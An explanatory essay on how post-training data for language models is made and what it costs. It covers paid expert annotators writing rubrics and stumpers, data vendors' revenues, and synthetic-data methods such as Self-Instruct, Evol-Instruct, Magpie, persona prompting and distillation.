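The next change came from RL, which quickly improved models at software because a computer could check their attempts. But no program can check whether a financial analysis or an advertisement is good, so AI companies paid professionals to write detailed standards for good work in their fields. This account comes from 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese translation of a feature by the journalist Josh Dzieza, who interviewed more than 30 of these workers. He found job advertisements for chefs, management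 consultants, archivists, private detectives, police captains, rental-counter clerks and an expert in the humour of North American teenagers.

Pay for annotators has risen as the work has required more qualified people. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) cites public estimates from 2023 that put data annotation at about $1 to $50 an hour. Recruiters now advertise $400 an hour for attorneys, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), and Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) reports a top rate of $1,000 an hour.

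Most contractors earn far less than those rates suggest. Mercor pays over $2 million a day to more than 30,000 people who are active each week, or about $470 a week each on average, according to *When you go from $2 million a month* (Brazeal and Shimozawa, 2026), a post on its engineering blog. By August, it was paying 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in the Malaysian paper The Star. The average had doubled to about $930 a week, which is 21 hours at $45 an hour or a little over two hours at $400. Either the typical rate is much closer to $45, or people get very few hours.

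### How people make the data

Katya, as the article calls a former journalist Dzieza interviewed, found Mercor through an advertisement for copywriting at $45 an hour and up. An AI interviewer called Melvin asked her about her résumé. She then had to sign a contract, pass a background check and install monitoring software. According to Contrary Research, an investor's research service, candidates usually have a 20-minute video interview with an AI voice agent, which they can retake up to three times. Some roles also require a written exercise in which the candidate assesses replies to a prompt.

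Katya joined several hundred people on a project already under way. Each of them wrote a request that a user might send to a chatbot, then an ideal answer to it, then a detailed list of what makes an answer ideal. Each item took hours, and reviewers then checked it. Nobody told Katya which company's model she was helping to train or what the project was for. The client paused the project two days after she started, and it was cancelled a few days later.

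The list of criteria is the rubric, and it is often the part developers want most, because they can use it to grade any number of new answers. Advisor Perspectives compares writing one to designing a bar exam. For an invented example, suppose the office worker asks for a sheet of quotes with up-to-date prices, and the folder contains two price lists that disagree. A rubric might look like this:

| Criterion | Points |
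|---|---|
| Takes prices from the current list | 5 |
| Adds FALSE and the dollar signs to the lookup formula | 3 |
| Tells the worker that the two lists disagree | 3 |
| Changes a price that neither list supports | −4 |

A reply that repairs the formula but uses last year's price list without saying so gets 3 points out of 11. A program could check the formula, but the developer is paying for someone who can judge the other criteria, which requires knowing that a quote at an outdated price is a worse mistake than an untidy sheet.

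Vendors have divided the work around this basic item into many jobs. Some people grade other people's rubrics. Some use a finished rubric to score a chatbot's replies or to write the ideal answer. Others explain each step they took to reach an answer, in the style of a chatbot thinking aloud, giving the model a reasoning trace to imitate. Vendors also organise lawyers, bankers or teachers into teams that role-play a firm, with email accounts and calendars, and produce a hundred or more files for models to work with later.

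The hardest requests to write are "stumpers", which the current model must get wrong. A model may solve advanced physics problems and then tell a traveller to change trains between two lines that never meet, so experts can't rely on their own sense of difficulty and have to try one request after another. The price of an item therefore depends on the model as well as on the expert's hourly rate. Katya's later project was almost identical to her first, but she also had to stump the model, in the same time allowance and for $8 an hour less.

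### When contributors use chatbots

Data companies sell human expertise, so they forbid contributors to use AI. Mercor tracks its contractors with software called Insightful, which times them to the second and monitors their computer activity. The companies say they need such software to record hours accurately and prevent cheating.

But deadlines push people to use chatbots. A retail expert in Dzieza's article was writing stumpers about inventory dashboards, and the time allowed for each one fell from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. She switched off Insightful, asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to change her request so they would fail it, and had another chatbot check whether the result sounded like AI. If it did, she asked for a more human version. Employees of data companies told Dzieza that filtering out such material is a constant battle.

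The damage from chatbot-written items depends on the type of item. Anyone can check whether a question stumps a model by running the model on it, no matter who wrote the question. There is no such test for a rubric or an ideal answer. If a chatbot wrote one of those, the developer has paid an expert's rate for distillation from a model it could have used directly for very little.

Vendors, like contributors, have a reason to cheat. 虎嗅网 cites reports of Chinese vendors paying experts to put their names on synthetic data. Model developers have begun to run ablations, training with and without a batch of data to see whether it helps, and have blacklisted vendors whose data turned out to be poor. Ablations are probably a better safeguard than monitoring keystrokes, because they measure what the developer wants to know. But they take computing power, and a batch can be useful on average even if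 it contains a lot of pasted text.

Some contributors do part of their work unpaid. A television writer called Chris told Dzieza that he turned off the timer while reading instructions and whenever he ran over his time allowance, because he feared being removed from the project. Recorded hours therefore understate how long some of this data takes to make, and a developer that used them to budget for a larger collection would set aside too little money.

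### What developers spend with data vendors

Mercor had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, according to financial documents seen by The Information. That implies revenue of about $360 million in 2025. AI model makers accounted for 91% of the half-year revenue, and Mercor has told potential investors that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are among its top customers.

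About two thirds of Mercor's revenue goes to contractors. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's report, adds that Mercor's gross margin was about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026. Revenue of $614 million over 181 days is $3.4 million a day. Two thirds of that is $2.3 million, close to Mercor's own figure of "over $2 million", which Brazeal and Shimozawa gave in May.

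Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, gives larger estimates of Mercor's annualised sales, at $2 billion in June and $3 billion at the end of October. Annualised figures scale recent sales up to a full year, so they show how fast Mercor is growing rather than how much it has taken in.

| Vendor | Reported gross revenue | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Mercor | $614 million | first half of 2026 |
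| Handshake's AI business | about $1 billion | a year, as of August 2026 |
| Scale AI | about $870 million | 2024 |

Handshake began as a site where students look for their first jobs. Its chief executive, Garrett Lord, gave the billion-dollar figure on a podcast, and 虎嗅网 reports that 60% to 70% of it goes to the experts, which leaves about $300 million. *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* (Zhu and Kang) quotes Scale AI's figure from Bloomberg. Scale expected to reach $2 billion in 2025, but its founder left for Meta that year, and *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO* (Dina, 2026) describes the company as turning towards business customers. *The Little-Known Startup That Has Surged Past Scale AI* (Palazzolo and Weinberg) reported that Surge AI had by then overtaken Scale without raising outside investment.

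Chinese developers buy this kind of data too. The six largest spend about $500 million a year with American labelling companies, according to a Forbes estimate in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*. Osawa's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor plans to open an office in Asia, partly to sell to Chinese developers. China also has its own vendors. UniPat, which is less than a year old, was reportedly in talks in September to raise money at a $2.5 billion valuation.

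Nobody has published a careful total for the industry. willdepue estimates that spending across all vendors is roughly $7 billion a year, not counting data that AI companies make internally. *the invisible labor of ai*, an Online Journalism Awards entry, gives $10 billion. Its wording implies that this is Mercor's business alone, which is far too high, so the figure makes more sense as an industry total. willdepue also expects spending to exceed $100 billion a year by 2030. To get there from $7 billion, spending would have to almost double every year for four years. Mercor has grown faster than that, but it is a lot to expect of a whole industry.

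### Does labelling cost more than computing power?

Zhu and Kang make the best-known case that human data costs more than the computing used to train models. They added up the estimated 2024 revenues of the main labelling companies, including Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox. They also added up the reported computing costs of training leading models released that year, such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3. The labelling total was about 3.1 times the computing total. They conclude that human data will be the bottleneck for AI progress if current trends continue.

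Zhu and Kang support this with two models whose developers published the training cost and the amount of data. MiniMax-M1 is a reasoning model from a Chinese company, and SkyRL-SQL is a small model that turns questions into database queries. They assumed a person would charge $100 per training item. The last row of the table adds the price per item at which data and computing would have cost the same.

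| | MiniMax-M1 | SkyRL-SQL |
|---|---|---|
| Training items | about 140,000 | 600 |
| Data cost at $100 an item | $14 million | $60,000 |
| Computing cost of training | $500,000 | $360 |
| Data cost ÷ computing cost | 28 | 167 |
| Break-even price per item | $3.57 | $0.60 |

Zhu and Kang point out that even if their price for data is ten times too high, data still costs about 3 times as much as computing in one case and 17 times as much in the other. The break-even prices are stronger evidence that data costs more, because no lawyer or engineer will write and check a training problem for $3.57.

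But these are estimates of what the data would have cost if people had made it. As far as anyone has reported, neither developer paid these amounts, and Zhu and Kang say the $100 price applies to human labelling, not distillation. At $100 each, the 104,869 RL prompts for Olmo 3 would have cost $10.5 million, but the team got most of them from existing public collections. The computing costs are also unusually low because both models started from base models that were already pretrained.

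For new professional work, though, $100 is probably too low. Three hours at $45 is $135, and a vendor that passes two thirds of its revenue to contractors would charge about $200. In China, 虎嗅网 reports prices of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for a record of a user's actions, and around 10,000 yuan (about $1,500) for a complete record of a piece of office work. So the right price could range from almost nothing to over a thousand dollars, depending on whether a developer needs something new.

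A more serious flaw in the industry-wide ratio of 3.1 is that it compares everything customers spent on labelling in a year with the cost of a handful of final training runs. Labelling revenue includes data for experiments, tests, models that were never released, and customers who don't train leading models. Zhu and Kang note in their footnotes that the computing figure leaves out experiments. It also leaves out the cost of building data centres. A fair comparison would include research on both sides or on neither. Vendor revenue does miss some data costs, such as licences and the staff who make data inside AI companies, but those omissions are probably much smaller.

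OpenAI expected to spend far more on training than on acquiring data. It forecast training costs of over $9 billion in 2025 and up to $19 billion in 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion*. If that forecast is about right, OpenAI's training bill for 2026 is nearly twice the highest estimate of what the whole world pays data vendors. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* mentions a forecast of $500 million for acquiring training data in a single year, which is about 6% of the 2025 training forecast or 3% of the 2026 one. OpenAI actually spent about $19 billion on all research and development in 2025, according to a Financial Times analysis of audited figures reported in The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026).

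Zhu and Kang's growth estimate also has a problem. They report that labelling costs rose 88-fold between 2023 and 2024, while computing costs rose 1.3-fold. Scale AI took in $870 million in 2024. If its revenue had grown 88-fold, it would have taken in about $10 million in 2023, which is implausibly little for a company that already had a large workforce writing and rating answers for chatbots. The 88-fold figure looks more like an average of companies' growth rates, and Zhu and Kang acknowledge that it is largely due to Mercor, which grew from almost nothing.

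For a final round of RL on an existing model, new human-made tasks would cost far more than the computing. But across the whole process of producing a model, an AI company spends much more on computing than on data. Data could still limit progress despite being the smaller expense, because money can't always buy more experts or better rubrics.

### The text that nobody paid for

Post-training data looks expensive partly because developers got their pretraining text for almost nothing. Kandpal and Raffel estimated what it would cost to pay people to write from scratch the pretraining text for 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. They compared this with the cost of training each model, including hardware, energy and, for some models, salaries.

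Kandpal and Raffel chose assumptions that would keep their cost estimate low. They assume that writers produce 30 words a minute without stopping to think. At that speed, their own paper would have taken about two hours to write, but they report that it took considerably longer. They also assume a wage of $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries, which brings the cost to about a fifth of a cent per word. At this rate, the 40 million words of the Encyclopaedia Britannica would cost $85,560. Its publisher spent $32 million on the fifteenth edition before printing, nearly 400 times as much.

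Even so, the text would have cost roughly 10 to 1,000 times as much as training. The ratio was 300 for GPT-4 and 6,000 for DeepSeek-V3, which was unusually cheap to train. By the same arithmetic, the 15 trillion tokens behind Llama 3 would have cost about $24 billion. Kandpal and Raffel also compared the cost of ten companies' datasets with the companies' revenues, and three of the datasets would have cost more than a year's revenue.

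Kandpal and Raffel argue that fairness requires developers to compensate the writers, and their figure is a deliberately low estimate of the labour involved. It isn't a forecast of what developers will pay, since the text already exists and most of its authors wrote it for other reasons. It also assigns every word the same price, so a page of spam costs as much as a page of a medical textbook.

Zhu and Kang, like Kandpal and Raffel, find that data costs more than computing. But Zhu and Kang count actual payments by customers to labelling companies, mostly for a small amount of specialised material, while Kandpal and Raffel count hypothetical payments for an enormous amount of ordinary text. At a fifth of a cent per word, Mercor's revenue for the first half of 2026 would buy about 290 billion words, or roughly 1% of the training set for DeepSeek-V4. Developers can therefore afford human-made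 data only where a small amount has a large effect.

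## Having models write the prompts and answers

To use model-written SFT data, developers usually collect prompts, have a model answer them, throw out the bad items, and train on the rest. All the common sources of prompts still depend on something people wrote, though often they had already published it for other reasons. Answers are harder to get, because the developer needs a model that can already give good ones.

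### A small example

Suppose a developer pays office workers to write 1,000 spreadsheet requests like the one about the broken lookup formula. A model writes four variants of each, and 8% of the variants make no sense. The model then answers every usable prompt eight times. The numbers are invented except for the 8%, which matches what researchers found when they checked prompts written by GPT-3.

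| Step | What happens | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds | People write 1,000 requests | 1,000 prompts |
| Variants | The model writes four per seed | 5,000 prompts |
| Prompt filter | 320 variants make no sense and 680 nearly repeat another prompt | 4,000 prompts |
| Answers | The model answers each prompt eight times | 32,000 answers |
| Answer filter | 11,200 answers are wrong | 20,800 answers |
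| Best answer only | The developer keeps one good answer per prompt | 3,195 examples |

The last two rows assume that the model always gets 2,000 of the prompts right, gets 1,200 right half the time, and never gets the other 800 right. If the model succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one good answer in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. This chance is 99.6% when *p* = 0.5 and the model gets eight tries, so 1,195 of the 1,200 prompts it gets right half the time survive. None of the 800 hardest prompts survive, and a prompt with a 5% success rate would survive only a third of the time.

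Those 800 are probably the prompts the developer most wanted. Filtering shifts the data towards what the model already does well. Keeping all 20,800 good answers would shift it further, since 77% of them are for the easiest half of the prompts. The example also assumes somebody can tell a good answer from a bad one. A script can test a lookup formula, but many requests have no such test.

### Growing a small set of human seeds

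Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) introduced the basic method for expanding a small set of seed tasks in *Self-Instruct*. They and their labmates wrote 175 tasks, each with one worked example. At every step, they showed GPT-3 eight task descriptions, six written by people and two written earlier by GPT-3, and had it continue the list. GPT-3 then wrote an input and an output for each new task.

For tasks that involve sorting things into categories, the researchers had GPT-3 choose the answer first and then write an input to fit. When it wrote the input first for a grammar checker, for instance, it usually wrote a grammatical sentence, so nearly every example had the same answer.

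A new task entered the pool only if its ROUGE-L similarity to every existing task was below 0.7. ROUGE-L runs from 0 to 1 and measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. The process produced 52,445 tasks with 82,439 examples. One of the researchers checked 200 tasks and found that 92% made sense as instructions, but only 58% of the outputs were acceptable and 54% of the examples were right in every part.

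Training on this half-wrong data raised GPT-3's score on unseen tasks from 6.8 to 39.9. An early InstructGPT model, trained on human demonstrations, scored 40.8. GPT-3 had generated the data itself, so it can't have learned many new facts from it. It more likely learned to treat a request as something to carry out. Human-made data still did better when it resembled the test. Training GPT-3 on an existing collection of tasks in the test's style gave a score of 49.5, and adding the Self-Instruct data raised that to 51.6.

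Stanford trained its Alpaca model on 52,000 examples that an OpenAI model generated from these 175 seeds, and *REFINE-AF* (2025) still starts from the same 175. A lot of instruction data is therefore based on what one group of researchers in Washington thought of as a task.

Developers can also take seeds from existing tests. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, NVIDIA had models write new questions based on the training portions of many public benchmarks, and did not use the test portions. The team used these questions in pretraining rather than SFT. Adding them to 100 billion tokens of further training raised the score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, from 30.8 to 41.9, while mathematics scores barely changed. Some of the GPQA gain may come from practice with the format, as in Olmo 3's mid-training.

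### Rewriting prompts to make them harder

People tend to write easy prompts, because hard ones take effort and most annotators aren't experts. *WizardLM* (2023) presents Evol-Instruct, a method in which a model makes existing prompts harder. Each rewrite applies one of six operations, chosen at random. Five deepen the prompt by adding a constraint, asking for more depth, replacing something general with something specific, requiring more reasoning steps, or complicating the input. The sixth produces a new, rarer prompt in the same domain.

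The first rewrite of the broken lookup request might add the condition that the formula must still work after someone inserts a column. The next might add a table of sample data with a misspelled product name. The instructions limit each rewrite to 10 or 20 extra words, because a model trained only on extremely complicated prompts would be a worse general assistant.

Rewriting sometimes fails, and the method uses crude checks to catch failures. It rejects a new prompt if ChatGPT judges that it adds nothing, if the reply is short and contains the word "sorry", if the reply is only punctuation and filler words, or if the prompt has copied phrases from the rewriting instructions. The method tries rejected prompts again in the next round. Four rounds turned Alpaca's 52,000 prompts into 250,000, so this data also derives from the 175 seeds.

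*WizardLM* compared a model trained on 70,000 of these examples with one trained on 70,000 conversations that real users had shared on the site ShareGPT. ChatGPT had written the answers in both sets. Human judges preferred the model trained on evolved prompts, by 12.4 percentage points on the paper's own test and 3.8 points on an older one. The paper concluded that evolved prompts are better than human ones.

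A later comparison casts doubt on that conclusion. When another team trained the same base model on each collection, the ShareGPT data did slightly better, with a win rate of 9.7% against GPT-4 Turbo compared with 8.5% for Evol-Instruct. Neither comparison is perfectly controlled, but together they suggest that ordinary users' questions are hard to improve on by rewriting alone.

### Drawing prompts out of a chatbot

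The later comparison comes from *Magpie* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), which generates prompts without any seeds. A chatbot receives each conversation as one long text, in which a marker opens the user's turn. Xu and colleagues gave Meta's Llama-3-Instruct models only this marker. The models continued the text with what was most likely to come next, a question that a user might ask. The researchers then sent each question back in the normal format and saved the reply.

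Xu and colleagues collected 4 million pairs this way. On four GPUs, the smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, wrote 3 million questions in about an hour and a half, and answering them took 50 hours. They put the total cost at $0.12 per thousand pairs for that model and $1.10 for the one with 70 billion parameters. At the higher price, the 32,000 answers in the spreadsheet example would cost about $35. Paying people even $10 for each of the 1,000 seeds would cost $10,000.

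Xu and colleagues then trained the Llama 3 base model with 8 billion parameters on different collections. A GPT model judged the replies against GPT-4 Turbo's, with a correction for length:

| Training data | Examples | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct, written by the 8-billion-parameter Llama | 100,000 | 7.2% |
| WildChat, real users' conversations | 652,000 | 14.6% |
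| Magpie, written by the 8-billion-parameter Llama | 300,000 | 22.0% |
| Magpie, written by the 70-billion-parameter Llama and filtered | 300,000 | 25.1% |
| Meta's own post-training | over 10 million | 22.9% |

The first and third rows are the most useful comparison. The same model wrote both sets, so most of the difference probably comes from the prompts, though the Magpie set was also three times as large. The comparison with WildChat is weaker evidence about the effect of prompts, because different chatbots wrote the answers.

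Magpie's questions are mostly requests for information, and training on them gives weaker results in mathematics. On a test of school word problems, the model trained on the best Magpie set scored 47.9, against 71.7 for Meta's own version. Adding 150,000 mathematics, coding and reasoning items raised the score to 63.1.

Magpie still depends on human data, even though it uses no seeds. Llama-3-Instruct can imitate its users only because Meta trained it on over 10 million examples, and Magpie recovers part of what the model learned from them. Xu and colleagues suspect that models memorise the distribution of instructions they were trained on. Because Meta has kept the examples private, nobody outside the company can measure how much human work Magpie relies on.

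Researchers still compare new methods with Magpie and Evol-Instruct. For example, *HSS-Synth* (2026), a method for generating questions in the humanities and social sciences, includes both among its 14 baselines.

### Inventing people to ask the questions

A model given the same request a thousand times will write many similar prompts. Ge, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas*, vary the request by naming an imaginary person. A model asked for a florist's spreadsheet problem may write about stems that wilt before they sell, while a request for a hospital pharmacist's problem may lead it to write about expiry dates.

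Ge and colleagues at Tencent's AI lab in Seattle built a collection of a billion such descriptions. According to The Decoder, a model reads a web page, describes someone who would be connected with it, and then invents further people who have some relationship to the first. The human material is therefore the web pages. NVIDIA instead based its American personas on a statistical model of US census data, according to *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026), which makes the mix of ages, jobs and regions resemble the real population.

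Personas help a model use more of what it has learned about different people, but they can't supply information missing from its training text, such as what a pharmacist's stock records really look like. A reply in a Hugging Face discussion of the work acknowledges that the gain depends on how good the generating model is.

### Building prompts from web pages

Qin, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models*, use ordinary web pages in place of seeds. Their system, SynthLLM, first picks out pages on one subject. The team chose mathematics and found about 520,000 suitable pages in an open web collection. A model then writes questions in three ways:

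1. It copies any questions already on a page and writes more like them.
2. It lists the page's topics and concepts, then combines two or three of them in a new question.
3. It combines concepts from different pages. The system links concepts that appear on the same page, wanders from one to another at random, and gives the model the two pages that best match the concepts it collected.

In the third method, the chance of moving from one concept to another is almost exactly proportional to how often the two appear together, so the combinations are varied but rarely absurd. For spreadsheets, the method might combine exact-match lookups from the forum thread with currency conversion from another page to produce a prompt for a price list in euros.

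Recombining concepts produces more useful questions from each page. In one test, Qin and colleagues generated up to 150 questions from each of 2,000 pages. Adding more questions from their second and third methods kept improving the trained model, while adding more made by rephrasing or with personas stopped helping. With the full set of pages, a 3-billion-parameter model averaged 37.8% on mathematics tests after training on questions from the first method, 39.6% with the second and 40.3% with the third. Some of the gap arose because the first method produced somewhat fewer distinct questions.

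*SelfCodeAlign* (2024) describes a similar approach for programming. A base model extracts concepts from real Python functions and writes new coding tasks based on them, guided by 21 worked examples. Both approaches start from material that people published, lessons in one case and code in the other, without knowing it would be used this way.

A newer refinement is to identify which prompts are missing before writing any. *AutoSFT* (2026) describes agents that read a model's test results and look for skills with too few training examples. The missing skill might be as narrow as repeating an instruction word for word while using no commas. One agent then writes examples of that skill. Each example has to pass an automated check by a program, a separate review of its meaning, and a comparison with the test questions to keep them out of the training data. People still have to write the tests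 that reveal the gaps.

### How much synthetic data helps

Qin and colleagues also measured how a model's errors fall as synthetic SFT data grows. They trained models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on between 100,000 and 7.4 million examples, and fitted this formula to their error rates on a mathematics benchmark called MATH:

L(D) = B / (D_l + D^β) + E

*L* is the error rate and *D* is the number of synthetic tokens. *E* is the error that would remain with unlimited data, and *B* and *β* set how fast the rest shrinks. *D_l* represents what the model had already learned about the subject in pretraining, and the curve fits badly without it. With no synthetic data, the error is *B*/*D_l* + *E*, so a model that knows more mathematics starts with a lower error.

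For the smallest model, *β* is 0.34, so halving the part of its error that more data can remove takes at least 2^(1/0.34) ≈ 7.7 times as much data.

The largest training set had 4.5 billion tokens. The formula, fitted to smaller sets, predicted the larger two models' results at that size well. Qin and colleagues then used it to look much further ahead:

| Synthetic tokens | 3 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
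|---|---|---|
| 4.5 billion (measured) | 60.0% | 71.3% |
| 50 billion (predicted) | 74.7% | 78.6% |
| 300 billion (predicted) | 80.9% | 81.6% |
| 1 trillion (predicted) | 83.1% | 82.6% |
| 4 trillion (predicted) | 84.4% | 83.2% |

They conclude that gains level off at around 300 billion tokens, and that the 8-billion-parameter model gets close to its best performance with 1 trillion tokens, while the smaller one needs 4 trillion. Microsoft Research's general-audience account, *SynthLLM*, lists these figures among the key findings without mentioning that they are extrapolations.

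The levelling-off point deserves little confidence. It lies at 67 times the scale of the largest experiment, whereas the successful prediction extrapolated to only about twice the scale of its data. The projections also show the smaller model overtaking the larger one by the time training reaches 1 trillion tokens, which is hard to believe when both models come from the same family and use the same training data. At least one of the curves must be wrong at that range.

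Reaching 300 billion tokens also poses a practical problem. The 7.4 million examples average about 600 tokens each, so it would take roughly 490 million examples. Getting that many from 520,000 pages would require more than 900 questions per page, six times the most the team tried. The experiments do show that synthetic math data kept helping up to several million examples, with no sign of a limit at that scale.

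### Distillation

In the last step of all these methods, a model writes the answers, often by distillation from a stronger one. The older form of distillation trains the student to match the teacher's full set of probabilities at every position. If *p* is the teacher's probability for each possible next token and *q* is the student's, training minimises the sum of *p* × log(*p*/*q*) over all possible tokens. The student therefore learns how likely the teacher was to choose other tokens, as well as which one it chose.

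Language-model developers mostly use a simpler form, SFT on the teacher's written answers. This loses the information about near misses, but it needs only the teacher's text, so it works with any chatbot a developer can query.

Luo and colleagues rate synthetic generation as needing little human-labelled data but a great deal of computing power and help from other models. In distillation, the scarce resource therefore becomes the teacher model instead of human-labelled data. Li and colleagues list habits that a student model can pick up from the teacher's reasoning as well as its answers, such as how it divides a problem, how it expresses doubt and when it stops.

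### Which choices matter most

In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 experiments on building SFT data for reasoning. In each, they made 31,600 examples, trained the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on them and averaged its scores on eight tests of mathematics, code and science. They changed one step of the data-building process at a time and kept the best option before moving to the next step. The table gives some of the comparisons.

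| Choice | Better option | Worse option |
|---|---|---|
| Source of code questions | Programming puzzles from Stack Exchange: 38.8 | The weakest source tried: 21.6 |
| Number of code sources mixed | 2 sources: 41.3 | 16 sources: 36.4 |
| Which mathematics answers to keep | A random half: 41.6 | Answers a GPT model judged correct: 40.0 |
| Teacher for mathematics | QwQ-32B: 44.2 | DeepSeek-R1: 41.6 |

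The source of the questions mattered more than anything else in the table, but human questions had no general advantage. Training on one collection of model-written questions gave a score of 58.8 on the mathematics tests, compared with 58.5 for a human-written collection. In code and science, forum questions and textbook material worked well. Guha and colleagues found no clear pattern, and simple methods often matched elaborate ones.

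Mixing many sources made the results worse, but that doesn't necessarily mean variety is harmful. The experiment added sources from best to worst, so a mixture of 16 contained a lot of weaker material. The tests also covered only three subjects. A narrow set of questions would probably hurt a general assistant more, because it also has to handle tasks like cover letters and travel plans.

The best filters for choosing questions improved results in mathematics and code by 4% to 6% over random choice. For code, the best filter kept the questions that a small GPT model rated hardest, and for mathematics and science it kept those that got the longest replies.

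No filtering method gave a significant improvement over using every answer, even with some wrong ones included. Manning recommends strict filtering of a teacher's output, but the case for it seems weaker for this kind of data. A long solution with a mistake at the end can still contain many good steps, and Self-Instruct had already shown that models can learn from examples with many faults. In the spreadsheet example, throwing out the 11,200 wrong answers might have helped less than choosing better seeds.

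Sampling several answers to each question makes a small set of questions more useful. In science, training on about 2,000 questions with sixteen answers each worked at least as well as training on 31,600 questions with one answer each. The final OpenThoughts collection has 1.2 million examples with sixteen answers per question, which implies only about 75,000 questions. Repeated sampling therefore makes a shortage of new prompts less serious, at least for problems with long solutions.

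DeepSeek-R1 was the strongest model, but students learned more from QwQ-32B in every subject. DeepSeek-R1 beats QwQ-32B by 9%, 8% and 23% on three of the benchmarks. A third teacher, Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus, gave much worse results than either. QwQ-32B may have been the best teacher because it and the student both come from the Qwen family, which could make its text easier for the student to imitate. The experiments don't test that explanation, and a different student might learn more from a different teacher.

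Magpie's results support this. Before filtering, the set that Llama's 8-billion-parameter model wrote was as good for training as the one from the 70-billion-parameter model, with a win rate of 22.0% compared with 21.7%. A developer should therefore try several teachers rather than pay for the one with the highest scores, although the teacher must be able to solve the problems.

With the best choices combined, the student averaged 55.3 on twelve tests. DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size, which learned from R1, averaged 42.9.

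### How much of the data people still write

People wrote almost none of the answers in the SFT data for the larger Olmo 3 reasoning model. Only 3.4% of the examples use prompts from WildChat, but the total share of human-written prompts is higher because Ettinger and colleagues also used public collections such as OpenThoughts, which contain questions from forums and competitions.

In the OpenThoughts collection, for example, about 850,000 of the 1.2 million examples, or 71%, are mathematics problems that a model wrote. The other 29% are code and science questions that come from people, either directly or through a model that extracted them from textbooks. Models wrote all the answers. The mathematics problems also trace back to human-written ones, since their source grew out of two older benchmarks.

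The label "human data" can be misleading. Both *HSS-Synth* and *Magpie* class WildChat as human-written, although a chatbot wrote half of every conversation. In SFT research, "human data" now often means that a person asked the question. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) more carefully describes synthetic instruction sets as still based, at their core, on human-generated data.

### Permission to use a teacher

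Open reasoning data became possible when some companies let users see the long reasoning of their models, among which Guha and colleagues name Gemini, QwQ and DeepSeek-R1. A company can make distillation harder by showing only the final answer or a summary, because the student model then has no reasoning to imitate.

Contracts are another barrier. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all forbid customers from using their models' output to build competing models. The terms are difficult to enforce against a careful copier, since requests for training data can look like ordinary use. But they matter to a company that publishes its methods or has something to lose in court, which is one reason open projects rely so heavily on Qwen and DeepSeek.

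Models that anyone can download also come with conditions. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a model trained partly on synthetic data that NVIDIA generated with Qwen and DeepSeek models. Under NVIDIA's agreement, anyone who releases a model trained on that data has to follow the Qwen and DeepSeek licences. The paper presents EngGPT2 as "sovereign" AI, but the model is subject to two Chinese companies' terms because it was trained on an American company's data.

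### When there is no better teacher

A company with the strongest model can use it to teach smaller and cheaper ones. To improve the strongest model itself, the company can have it answer each prompt many times and train it on the best attempts, but this method has a limit, as the 800 lost prompts in the spreadsheet example show.

*Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) describes an attempt to have a 27-billion-parameter model write its own training solutions for ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few coloured grids. The team used programs to generate 1,000 new puzzles, but the model solved only 5 of the 45 it tried. On 28 inputs from another collection, it solved none and ran out of space every time. The team instead trained on explanations computed from the programs that had made the puzzles. Those explanations are reliable because the program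 contains the rule, but most office tasks have no such program.

A weaker model can sometimes write tasks harder than the ones it can do. Ettinger and colleagues needed tasks on very long documents to train Olmo 3, and had the older OLMo 2 write them. They cut each document into sections, found the important phrases by counting words, and gave OLMo 2 a few short snippets about each phrase, so it never had to read the whole document. It used the snippets to write summaries, quizzes and dialogues, which the team inserted into the full document. Training on these documents worked better than training on the unaltered ones.

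RL doesn't need worked answers to learn from. *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning* (2026) points out that SFT needs written reasoning from people, a frontier model or a known solution, while RL can work from the final answer alone. In its experiments, training with RL on problems generated by fixed rules also improved performance on real questions that require combining several facts, while SFT didn't. A developer at the frontier therefore needs people to supply a hard task and a way to recognise success, rather than a full demonstration.

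## Choosing fewer and better examples

A thousand well-chosen examples can turn a strong model into a good chatbot or make it much better at competition mathematics. This works only if the model already has most of the skill from earlier, far more expensive training. Choosing good examples is also hard, and many published methods do no better than picking at random. Methods that match examples to a known target often do better.

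### LIMA

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on 1,000 examples, with no preference data or RL. They took 400 questions and answers from Stack Exchange, 200 articles from wikiHow, 150 stories from a Reddit writing forum and 50 items from an existing set of language tasks, and wrote the other 200 themselves. The prompts covered many subjects, but the answers all had the style of a helpful assistant. From Stack Exchange, for instance, the team kept only highly rated answers of moderate length and rejected any written in the first person.

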